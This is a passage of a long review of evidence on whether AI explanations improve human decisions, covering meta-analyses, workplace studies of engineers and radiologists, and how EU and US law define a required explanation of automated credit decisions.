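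We can also convert the effect into the chance that a random person from the better group scores higher than a random person from the other group. An effect of 0 means a 50% chance. For other effects, we can calculate the chance by assuming that both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width.

Even if explanations had exactly the same effect everywhere, results would differ between experiments, because each one tests only a sample of people. Heterogeneity is the variation beyond that. Statisticians measure it with I², the percentage of the variation that chance doesn't account for:

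I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

Here k is the number of results, and Q is the sum of their squared distances from the average, with more precise results weighted more heavily. If chance were the only cause of variation, Q would be about k − 1. For 68 results with a Q of 133.48, I² is (133.48 − 67) / 133.48, or 50%.

### How much explanations add

Those 68 results come from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), which pools 33 studies from 27 reports. Participants decided, for example, whether online comments were toxic, whether mushrooms were edible, or whether borrowers would repay. Haag included only experiments that gave each participant one kind of help, so that nobody could carry over what they had learned with one kind to another.

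People given AI advice and explanations outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, with a 95% interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) from 0.28 to 0.76. A random person with this help would outscore a random person without it about 64% of the time. But this comparison includes the benefit of the advice itself. People given both advice and explanations outperformed people given advice alone by only 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16), which means they would score higher about 52.5% of the time. If one standard deviation is 10 percentage points of accuracy, that is about one more correct decision in every hundred. The two comparisons draw on partly different experiments, so we can't subtract one figure from the other, but most of the benefit clearly comes from the advice.

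Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias by checking, for example, whether the researchers had assigned people to groups at random and whether they had excluded participants afterwards. The table shows how much explanations added to AI advice in different parts of the pool:

| Results included | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
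| Studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Examples of similar cases | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The most trustworthy studies are therefore compatible with no benefit. Only four studies were at high risk of bias, which is very few for establishing a trend, but without them the overall effect falls to 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15). Haag's ratings were also fairly lenient, because a study without a published analysis plan could count as low risk if it had no other problems. Researchers without such a plan have more freedom to pick a favourable analysis.

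Four years earlier, Schemmer and colleagues had estimated almost the same benefit from explanations, 0.07, using nine articles. Their interval ran from −0.15 to 0.30, so they couldn't tell whether explanations helped or harmed. They also counted the AI's confidence percentage as an explanation, whereas Haag treated it as part of ordinary advice. The estimate hardly depends on this choice, which is reassuring, but the two analyses share several experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

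### Whether the kind of explanation matters

The differences between the three kinds of explanation in the table are not statistically significant. If all three were equally useful, chance would produce differences at least this large about half the time. Attributions are the only kind whose interval excludes zero, but that doesn't show they are more useful than the other two. If the choice of method were the main way to make explanations useful, we might expect some kinds to do clearly better than others.

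This doesn't prove that attributions and counterfactuals are equally useful. The interval for counterfactuals includes both a small benefit and a small harm. Haag's category also includes "anchors", which are the opposite of counterfactuals because they identify changes that would leave the output the same. Averaging the two might hide a difference between them. Still, these results don't suggest that a hospital could improve its doctors' diagnoses by replacing attributions with counterfactuals.

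The result is evidence against changing the explanation method as the main way to improve outcomes, but it doesn't test whether faithful explanations work better. It groups explanations by kind, so a saliency map that describes the model counts the same as one that would look the same for a random network. Haag could not compare valid explanations with invalid ones, because most of the studies did not report the necessary measurements. Nearly all of the studies used post-hoc methods, so Haag also couldn't compare those methods with interpretable models, and these figures don't test Rudin's proposal.

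The average may therefore be low partly because many of the explanations were wrong, as a supporter of the machine learning view could argue. But people with the readable apartment model did not make better estimates, and Bansal and colleagues' hand-picked phrases worked about as well as LIME's. Those experiments make it doubtful that more faithful explanations alone would raise the average effect from 0.09 to a large one.

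### Whether the setting matters

The human-factors view predicts that explanations will help in some settings and fail in others. The 68 pooled results had an I² of 50%, which means that about half the variation between them is more than chance, as this view would predict. When Haag removed the five most influential results, however, I² fell to 15%, while the average barely moved, from 0.09 to 0.10. Apart from a handful of results, explanations seem to have added a similarly small amount across quite different tasks, which counts against large effects of context, at least within this pool.

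The effect of explained advice compared with no help varied much more across experiments. I² was 86%, and still 84% after Haag removed the three most influential results. So the setting seems to matter a lot for whether AI advice helps, and less for how much explanations add to it.

Haag instead takes the variation as a sign that the benefit depends heavily on conditions. This draws on cognitive fit theory, which holds that people do better when the form of the information suits the task. A counterfactual might help someone exploring a problem but hinder someone who has to sort cases quickly. That is plausible, but Haag didn't rate how well each explanation fitted its task, so the analysis can't show that fit made the difference. Testing that would require rating the fit before looking at the results.

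The fall to 15% also calls for some caution, because removing the most extreme results usually reduces the variation, and those results may come from the experiments where context mattered most. However, chance alone would make about three of 68 results as extreme as Haag's cut-off, so five is not many.

I² is also a proportion, so it can be low when experiments are small, because chance variation swamps real differences. Schemmer and colleagues also give a prediction interval, the range where they expect the true effect in a new setting to fall. For explanations compared with advice alone, it runs from −0.59 to 0.74. At the low end, a random person with explanations would outscore a random person without them only 34% of the time, and at the high end, 70%. Context could therefore matter a lot. However, the interval comes from only 11 comparisons, and the one with the largest benefit, a task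 on choosing insulin doses, gave that kind of explanation to just 15 people.

The more serious limitation is that Haag's pool covers a narrow range of settings. Every task was a classification task, in which people choose between fixed options and each choice is right or wrong. Haag left out estimation tasks, such as pricing an apartment, and studies that showed explanations only after a task to help people learn for the next one. The figures therefore apply to decisions like the loan officer's, but they can't show whether the applicant, the developer and the regulator need different explanations, which is a large part of the human-factors view.

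### Better decisions or more agreement

A small average gain in accuracy doesn't show that people have learned to tell good advice from bad, because they may only be agreeing more with an AI that is right more often than they are. Schemmer and colleagues found some evidence that explanations helped people make this distinction in only one of the nine articles they examined, the one about fat in meals.

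The invented loan officer's correct decisions rose from 74 to 78 in every hundred even though the officer caught fewer errors. With a standard deviation of 10 points, that rise would be an effect of 0.4, more than four times Haag's average. In a meta-analysis of accuracy, it would count as a clear success for explanations, although the lender wrongly refused some applicants because the officer had stopped noticing the model's mistakes.

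*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance more directly, by how people responded to right and wrong advice. The studies tested various ways of improving reliance, including explanations. Appropriate reliance improved in seven studies and got worse in five, and six found no clear effect. This count ignores the size of each study and mixes explanations with other interventions, so it can't replace a pooled estimate. But it gives little reason to think that the small gain in accuracy hides a large improvement in reliance.

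### When people and AI work together

A lender also needs to know whether a loan officer with AI advice does better than the officer or the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they did worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

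Explanations made no significant difference to that shortfall, which was 0.25 with them and 0.21 without. This evidence is weaker than Haag's because it compares different experiments, and the ones with explanations might have used tasks less suitable for teamwork. Haag mostly compared groups within the same experiment. The two results are nevertheless consistent, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers put less emphasis on explanations.

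Relative skill mattered far more. When people were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One research team studied both situations with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
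| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, what a person knows about the task matters more than the information the system provides about itself, which favours the human-factors view. But the pattern could also arise because, when the AI is much better than the person, overruling it is usually a mistake, however carefully people choose when to do it. Models have also improved greatly since June 2023, so adding a person probably lowers accuracy on more tasks now.

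### Whether people had a chance to learn

In most of these experiments, people had to judge when to trust the AI without learning whether their decisions were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, and participants learned the correct answers as they went along in only ten of the 74 papers.

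Berger and colleagues found that this feedback was associated with better results when people also had explanations. With explanations but no feedback, people working with the AI did worse than the better of the human or AI alone by 0.31 (0.11 to 0.48). With both, they did better by 0.30, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Without explanations, there was no good evidence that feedback made a difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that people need feedback to learn when an explanation is a sign of good advice.

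The idea is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have had better results for other reasons. The estimate for explanations with feedback rests on 24 results from four studies. In one of these, by Bansal and colleagues, people and AI were evenly matched on the tasks, which gave them an unusually good chance of doing better together than either did alone. The direction of the pattern stayed the same when Berger and colleagues accounted for the other factors in the original analysis, but they acknowledge that only new experiments can establish the cause. Their 0.30 measures how people and AI did together, not what the explanations added. In Bansal and colleagues' comparison, explanations didn't improve participants' overall accuracy, even though participants got feedback.

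If feedback turns out to be what makes explanations useful, they will help much more in some workplaces than in others. A radiologist may get a biopsy result within days. Our loan officer would wait months or years to learn whether an approved applicant repaid, and would never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

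## How organisations use explanations

Someone in an organisation has to decide who sees an explanation, as researchers do in an experiment. Studies from around 2020 found that explanations in workplaces mostly went to the engineers who had built the model.

### Explanations for the people who built the model

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about fifty people from about thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists whose teams didn't yet use explanation tools. The rest described how about twenty companies and non-profits had used them.

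Engineers were the most common readers, and they mainly used explanations to check a model before release. At one company that made software to monitor drivers' faces, heat maps showed engineers that a detector for raised cheeks was relying on the mouth. People often raise their cheeks when they smile, so the model had learned to use the smile as a cue. A faithful explanation is very useful here because the engineers can retrain the model.

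Bhatt and colleagues summarise eight uses of explanations. The readers were engineers in five of them, and loan officers, insurance analysts and content moderators in the other three. None was for applicants or customers. One organisation hoped to use counterfactuals to tell people how to correct their applications for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, but so far the readers were its own engineers.

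Another firm helped lenders explain their credit models with a method like SHAP, which gives each input a share of the model's output. Before a launch, risk analysts reviewed these shares to see whether the model relied on the same inputs as a person would. The firm preferred this method to LIME, whose explanations often clashed with human intuition. LIME has real faults, but choosing by intuition is risky because an explanation may look wrong when the model itself is flawed. For example, one program sorted posts about religion by words in their headers, and an explanation that looked wrong exposed this.

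Most of the organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so they were probably more interested in explanations than the average company. If even they rarely showed explanations to customers, it's unlikely that many others did.

More recent evidence from finance suggests that explanations now reach more employees. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2026), a review of earlier research, reports that post-hoc methods have become standard wherever financial institutions use complex models. Some institutions are testing language models that turn SHAP's shares into plain text for call-centre staff and compliance officers. This makes the explanations easier to read but adds another step at which they can become unfaithful.

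Evite and colleagues also interviewed twenty finance professionals, including executives, developers and regulators, between April and November 2025. The interviewees treated accuracy and legal compliance as preconditions, and saw a system without them as a liability even if it was transparent. Speed and cost came next, because they determined whether a system was practical. Ease of understanding came after that, because it affected whether employees trusted the system, used it and could defend its results. The study covers the people who have to defend decisions, so it doesn't show whether borrowers now get better explanations than they did in 2019.

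### Data scientists who misread their tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether explanations work well for engineers, who know what a model is and have time to study it. They first asked six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work. They then planted six such problems in a dataset and a model, and watched eleven other data scientists examine both, each using one of two tools.

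The dataset came from the 1994 US census, and the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five participants used SHAP. The other six used a generalised additive model, or GAM, which adds up one curve for each input so that people can read the model by looking at the curves. (Our first lender's formula is a simple GAM in which every curve is a straight line.)

The researchers changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, the average age, to imitate a careless way of filling in missing data. The charts then showed a suspicious jump in predicted income at 38. Only four of the eleven participants questioned it. One who didn't said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and concluded that it made sense. Only one participant noticed that the data listed the same kind of employer as "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt."

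On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were popular. Two others made little use of their tool, one of them after struggling to work out what SHAP's numbers meant.

Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 data scientists. About half saw the real charts, and the others saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. The false charts lowered people's confidence in the model. But few people in either group voiced suspicion, and those who saw false charts considered the model about as ready for use as those who saw real ones did. Around two thirds of all participants leaned towards using it. One person who had seen false charts made up a story about education, marriage and race to explain why the charts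 made sense.

Replacing a faithful explanation with a false one hardly changed what people were willing to do, which counts against the machine learning view. However, the survey was less realistic than the observation, since participants couldn't explore the data themselves. More experienced data scientists were also harder to fool.

The survey also supports Rudin's case for interpretable models. People with the GAM read the charts more accurately and with less effort than people with SHAP, and they were more sceptical of the model when the charts were false. Part of the difference may be due to how the two tools draw their charts. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for firmer foundations in explainability research, reports another advantage. Nine of the 43 researchers and practitioners it surveyed used only interpretable models, so they didn't have to verify that an explanation matched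 the model. They would still have to read the model carefully, which many of the GAM's users failed to do.

Practitioners may have become harder to please since then. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with fifteen specialists in language AI, ten from industry and five from universities, held between December 2023 and September 2024. About 73% were dissatisfied with the explanation methods they used. They mainly wanted explanations to be faithful and simple, but struggled to judge whether an explanation was good. The fifteen had experience of explaining language models, and were the few who agreed to talk out of 94 people contacted. Their dissatisfaction also doesn't show that they read explanations any better than the earlier data scientists did, because people can dislike a tool and still misread it.

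### What users ask for

Designers often have to turn an explanation method into something that customers can use. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, interviewed twenty of them at IBM, nearly all working on different products. Each designer listed questions that users asked about the AI, then went through a set of cards covering nine kinds of question:

- what data the system learned from
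- what its output means and how to use it
- how well it performs
- how it works overall
- why it gave this result
- why it didn't give another
- what would happen if an input changed
- what would have to change to get a different result
- what could change without affecting the result

The interviews produced 170 user questions, and the cards covered 124 of them. Some of the remaining questions were about how the system would change over time, what a term meant, or what other users had experienced. Designers often gave the highest priority to questions about why the system had or hadn't produced a result. They repeatedly put questions about performance last, partly because users without a technical background struggle to interpret a percentage.

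Many of these questions are about what users should do next. If a system warns a supply-chain manager that a delivery will be late, the manager wants to know whether the cause is bad weather, which nobody can change, or something a phone call could fix. A designer of a system for doctors reported that the doctors disliked explanations that amounted to "this is how I do it, take it or leave it". They already knew how to choose a treatment and wanted help with the evidence, so the designer made the system show statements from medical papers that matched the patient. Miller's proposal for evaluative AI rests on a similar idea.

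Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they heard about users only through designers, all at one company. A 2021 follow-up, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, describes interviews in which nine doctors and research nurses gave their own questions about a system for predicting medical complications. But even when people are asked directly, they can say only what they think they need. In the IBM interviews, counterfactuals came up in just three user questions, although researchers often recommend them. Users may not need them, or may never have seen a product that offered them.

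People may also not use the features they praise. In *Explainable AI Solutions for the U.S. Coast Guard Command Center*, Haque, Lapadula and colleagues (2024) worked with staff in Boston who answer distress calls. The staff most wanted help with data entry, so the researchers designed a mock-up that suggests entries from a call and highlights the words in the transcript behind each one. A reader could then notice, for example, that the software had transcribed "no oars" as "no, ours". The staff liked being able to check the source, but more than half the participants in Kim and colleagues' chatbot experiment never opened a link to a source, even though they were not handling emergencies. Haque and colleagues say the design still needs testing with real data.

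### Three radiology departments

Watching people at work avoids some of these problems. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied 40 radiologists in three departments of a large US teaching hospital for *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*. Over ten months from January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours there, recorded more than 1,000 cases and conducted 33 interviews.

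In every department, radiologists made their own judgment first and then looked at the AI's. The two judgments usually differed, and none of the three AI tools explained its results.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | CT scan made up of many thin slices | Eight mammogram images | One X-ray of the hand |
| AI output | Circles on suspicious spots | Shapes on suspicious spots | An age in years and months |
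| Radiologists' doubt beforehand | High | High | Lower |
| Usual response to disagreement | Investigated it, often changing the diagnosis | Dismissed it after a brief look | Looked again and kept their own estimate |

The lung radiologists were searching for nodules, small lumps that may be cancer. When the AI marked a spot they hadn't flagged, they zoomed in, changed the contrast, compared the scan with older ones and scrolled through the neighbouring slices. A spot that continues from slice to slice is probably a blood vessel, whereas one that ends abruptly may be a nodule. One radiologist investigated three unexpected marks, rejected one and added the other two to the diagnosis. Another investigated two and recognised them as normal parts of bones.

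These radiologists came to depend on the extra opinion. When the AI failed to load one afternoon, one of them messaged and phoned the technician, worked on another case while waiting, and only reluctantly finished the report without it.

The breast radiologists each saw more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on a case. They often dismissed the AI's marks because they had already judged the spot harmless or seen it on an older scan. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it," one said. They also wouldn't cancel a biopsy if the AI found nothing wrong. After years of checking marks they considered irrelevant, most thought the AI added little.

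To estimate bone age, radiologists compare a child's X-ray with a textbook that has one standard picture for each year of age. The AI gave answers such as "11 years 8 months", and the radiologists couldn't see how it had reached such precise estimates. In one case, a radiologist put a child between 8 and 9, while the AI's estimate was close to 10. The radiologist checked the same X-ray and textbook again to find out why, learned nothing new, and kept the original estimate.

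The lung radiologists managed to question the AI without an explanation because its answer pointed to a place on the scan, and the scan gave them several ways to investigate it. The highlighted path in the maze experiments similarly gave people something to check, but a bone age does not. The breast AI also pointed to a place on the image, however, so a checkable answer isn't enough if people have no time to check it or expect to learn nothing from doing so. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that three things mattered: whether the AI reduced the radiologists' doubts, how much time they had, and how much other evidence they could examine.

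This fits the human-factors view, since three equally opaque tools had very different effects in different settings. But the tools also differed, and the lung tool may have been more useful. Published research had found that the lung and breast tools were each about as good as radiologists at detecting cancer, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The study also doesn't show which department made better diagnoses, because the researchers had no long-term results for the patients. In one breast case, the AI hadn't marked an area that worried a radiologist, who called the patient back for more images. A colleague then judged the area harmless. If the first radiologist had relied on the AI, the patient might have avoided a second visit, but relying on it every time might mean missing some cancers.

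A leader of AI research at the hospital believed that doctors don't need explanations if they can see that a tool performs well, which is close to Alex London's position. The radiologists' behaviour counts against this as a prediction. The bone-age tool had agreed with specialists in over 95% of test cases on whether a child's development was normal, but radiologists still rarely changed their estimates because of it. Nobody found out whether explanations would have changed their minds, because the hospital's version left out the heat maps the algorithm could have produced to show which areas mattered most. An explanation would have given the breast radiologists more to read in under three minutes.

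Other workplace studies also suggest that explanations need support from the organisation. In *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, Simkute (2024) draws on a field study of scientists and AI developers to argue that experts need training and regular contact with the developers before explanations can help much. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) uses workplace cases to argue that teams should interpret explanations together, because no single employee has all the relevant expertise.

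### Why explanations stay inside the organisation

Some organisations share few explanations because they haven't decided what the explanations are for. Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations had no framework for making that decision. In some cases, executives promoted explainability as a principle and it became a formality. A better explanation method wouldn't remove this institutional obstacle.

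The goals also differ. *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman's commentary for the Brookings Institution, compares the goals in three documents: an engineering survey, an overview of DARPA's programme, and a policy briefing from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences.

| Engineering | Deployment | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Make sure the system works | Explain its reasoning | Promote trust |
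| Improve control over it | Describe its strengths and weaknesses | Protect against bias |
| Improve its performance | Show how it will behave in future | Follow regulations and policies |
| Discover new knowledge | Help people and machines work together | Give people a say in decisions |

The table is only a rough guide, because one document can't represent a whole profession. Still, giving people a say, the goal closest to what our loan applicant wants, appears only in the governance column. Newman concludes from the studies at IBM and by Bhatt and colleagues that explanation methods mostly served two of the engineering goals, making sure that systems work and improving them. If a lender's engineers choose the explanation method, they will probably choose one that suits their own needs.

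Trade secrets are mainly an institutional obstacle, because companies decide what to keep confidential, within limits that courts and regulators set. Companies have a technical reason to worry, since a competitor who collects enough explanations may be able to copy the model. But they also have less respectable reasons for secrecy. The IBM designers mentioned legal and marketing concerns, and some had found that explanations put users off by revealing reasoning that the users considered wrong or outdated. One described a product as a "victim of trying to be too transparent". If the reasoning really was wrong, the users were right to be put off, because the explanation had shown them a real fault in the product.

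Privacy is more of a technical problem. Some explanations reveal information about the people whose records were used to train the model. An insurer in Bhatt and colleagues' study wanted to explain a driver's premium by showing which past drivers had most influenced it. Depending on the details, a customer might learn something about a stranger's accidents. Researchers have developed methods that limit such leaks, and a company can avoid this one by not referring to other customers in its explanations.

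The insurer gave up because the calculation took too long and because the drivers it picked out were often extreme cases who influenced everybody's premium, so they did little to explain any one customer's premium.

Gaming is also partly a technical problem. One company in the study moderated user-uploaded images and tested its model by searching for the smallest change that would get a forbidden image past the filter. Bhatt and colleagues note that this is mathematically the same as searching for a counterfactual. An explanation that told users how to get an image accepted could therefore also teach them how to evade the filter.

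The risk that applicants will use an explanation to game a lender's decision depends on the input. An applicant can easily overstate how long they have lived somewhere, but can't easily hide missed payments that other lenders have reported. If the applicant responds to an explanation by paying bills on time, the lender has no reason to object. Checking addresses would prevent much of the cheating, so the lender could often improve its procedures instead of keeping its criteria secret.

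Time pressure can be a technical, human or institutional problem. Computing exact SHAP shares can take too long for a system that has to stop a fraudulent payment immediately. Busy users may not want to read explanations, and one IBM designer said doctors cared most about not having their workflow interrupted. Product teams also have release schedules, and the designers found them reluctant to spend time on explanations. Faster methods would help only with the first of these problems.

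*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* suggests that a human intermediary explain decisions to the people affected. An employee of our lender could tell the applicant about the two missed payments and ask whether the record was right, without revealing the whole formula. This would reduce the risks to trade secrets and privacy, and the employee could adapt the explanation to the applicant's questions. But the applicant would then depend on the employee to understand the model, and even data scientists often misread charts meant to explain such models.

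## What laws, courts and regulators count as an explanation

Our lender might prefer to send the applicant a one-line refusal, but the law in many countries requires more. Laws, judgments and regulators' guidance show what institutions accept as an explanation. They are weaker evidence of what helps people, because a lender can comply with a rule without the applicant learning anything useful.

### A refused phone contract in Austria

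In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, decided what "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision means. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to this information when the decision is about them. The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract worth €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, which had rated her a poor risk. She wanted to know why.

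The agency had told CK that it gave equal weight to certain socio-demographic facts about her. It had also sent her a score suggesting that her credit standing was very good, which could hardly explain why the operator had turned her down. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had broken the law. The agency sent CK nothing more, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the decision thought the agency had done enough. CK then went to another court in Vienna.

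That court asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert listed the data about CK, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check its account. This is close to what the machine learning view recommends, because someone with enough skill could use the list to reconstruct the score and catch a false explanation.

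The Vienna court then asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required all this. The CJEU first considered the word "meaningful", which differs between the official translations. The Dutch version uses a word for "useful", the Romanian one for "relevant" and the Spanish one for "significant", while the English and German words can mean both intelligible and valuable. The judges decided that these meanings complement each other. They also reasoned that the information is meant to help people use their right to contest a fully automated decision, and that this right can't fully protect people who don't understand the reasons for it.

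They concluded that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a form that is concise and easy to understand. A complex formula doesn't meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. But a company can't escape the duty by pointing out that its system is complicated. The table shows how the ruling divides up the information that CK might want:

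| Information | What the CJEU decided |
|---|---|
| The facts about her that the agency used | She can get them through her general right to see her own data |
| The credit profile behind the refusal | The same right covers it |
| How the agency produced that profile | The agency must explain this in plain language |
| The full formula | The agency doesn't necessarily have to disclose it, and sending only the formula would not be enough |
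| Trade secrets and other people's data | The agency must show them to a data protection authority or court, which decides how much she may see |

The ruling therefore requires explanations to be both faithful and intelligible. The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that merely sounds reasonable. The judges added that if CK's real profile differed from the result the agency had sent her, the agency would have to explain the difference. But they also said that a true and complete account is not enough, as Clancey had concluded from MYCIN's rules.

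### Counterfactuals and trade secrets in the ruling

The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the judges didn't use the term. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), repeats the suggestion and adds that people must be able to understand both which of their data a company used and how it used them.

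Counterfactuals fit the ruling well because a company can produce them faithfully even for a model that nobody can read. It changes one input, runs the same model again and reports the result. Our second lender could find that a better-paid job would raise the applicant's score from 500 to 570, which SHAP's shares did not show. It is less clear whether a LIME explanation would be acceptable. LIME's weights come from a simple approximation of the model near one applicant, so they are not principles that the model itself applied.

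If our first lender gave only one counterfactual, that 20 thousand more income would have been enough, the applicant would still not learn that the formula also uses missed payments and years at an address. That would probably not satisfy the CJEU, which requires that people be able to understand which of their data a company used. The lender could solve this by listing all three inputs and giving a counterfactual for each.

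The ruling also deals with Rudin's point that a customer can't tell whether an explanation of a black box is true. The Vienna court had worried that if CK couldn't check the agency's account, the agency could tell her anything. The CJEU held that a company claiming the necessary information is a trade secret must hand it to an authority or court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. CK therefore may not be able to check everything herself. Austrian law normally denied people access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, and the judges held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a general rule.

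This is an institutional solution to a technical problem. CK doesn't have to understand models, because an authority can employ people who do. But the authority would need the kinds of technical test that the machine learning view recommends, since a judge, like CK, can't tell whether a plausible explanation of a neural network is faithful just by reading it. The solution also depends on somebody complaining, and CK's case took years.

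The right applies only to decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender makes the final decision. A lender whose staff really weigh each application themselves would still fall outside the rule.

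### Explanations under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers some of these remaining cases. It puts the strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 13 sets out what the company that supplies such a system must tell the organisation that uses it (the "deployer"), and Article 86 sets out what the deployer must tell the people affected.

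Under Article 13, suppliers must make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must provide instructions covering the system's purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances in which it may cause harm. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how well the system works for particular groups of people. For example, a loan officer could learn from them that the system's scores are less reliable for recent immigrants. Kaur and colleagues' imagined doctor lacked this kind of information, which feature attributions would not provide.

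Article 13's standard is whether the deployer can use the system properly, which is close to the human-factors view. It doesn't require every system to explain each output, and the instructions must describe features that help explain the output only "where applicable". But suppliers must meet the standard partly through the system's design, so a good manual may not make up for a model whose output nobody can interpret.

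Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives affected people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't cover systems used in critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, or cases where other EU law already provides the same right.

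This right extends to decisions that people make with the help of AI. Suppose a loan officer refuses the applicant with 520 points after looking at the score and then considering the whole application. The GDPR right may not apply, because a person made the decision. Under Article 86, the lender would have to say how the officer used the score and what else mattered. Buijsman similarly argues for explaining the decision, and not necessarily the model. But Article 86 doesn't specify how much a deployer must reveal about the model, and a lender could try saying only that "the score was one factor among several". A court would have to decide whether that explanation is meaningful.

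A lender that bought its model from a supplier needs the supplier's information to write a good explanation for the applicant, so Article 86 depends partly on Article 13.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

Most of the EU's AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027.

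The amendment postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, though some summaries make it look broader. Leaseurope (2026), which represents leasing companies, describes it as moving "the AI Act provisions for high-risk AI systems". Article 13 is in Section 2, so it moved to December 2027. The amendment's list of changes goes straight from Article 77 to Article 95, so Article 86, in Chapter IX, is unchanged. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from a think tank on privacy law, confirms that the general starting date did not change either, so on paper the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026.

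However, an applicant may not be able to use Article 86 yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6 is the rule that makes the systems in Annex III high-risk. Because Article 6 is in Section 1 of Chapter III, nearly all of it won't apply until December 2027. A lender could argue that until then its scoring system isn't legally high-risk, so Article 86 doesn't cover it.

The other obstacle is an exemption for older systems. Under the amended Article 111, if a high-risk system was on the market before the date Chapter III takes effect for that type of system, the Act covers its operators, including deployers, only if its design changes significantly after that date. For credit scoring the date is 2 December 2027, so the exemption seems to protect every lender that uses a system already on the market before then. It could last indefinitely if the supplier never changes the design significantly.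 Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The applicant could reply that anyone can read the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers could easily have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to. Lawmakers said the delay was due to a lack of standards and national authorities, but a lender doesn't need a technical standard to tell someone why it turned them down. This is a reasonable argument against the first obstacle, but it doesn't overcome the exemption for older systems. The most likely reading is that Article 86 is formally in force but gives little or nothing to someone a private lender refuses in December 2026.

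If a court disagreed, lenders would already owe applicants an explanation, while their suppliers would have another year before they had to provide the information required by Article 13.

Our first lender's formula also may not count as AI. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to generate outputs, and excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. If a manager chose the weights of 2, 5 and −40, the formula is probably outside the Act, but it could be covered if the weights were learned from past loans. The GDPR already gives our applicant a right to an explanation of a fully automated refusal, however the lender chose the weights.

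### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, decades before modern machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give a refused applicant specific reasons or explain how to request them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to state the principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards.

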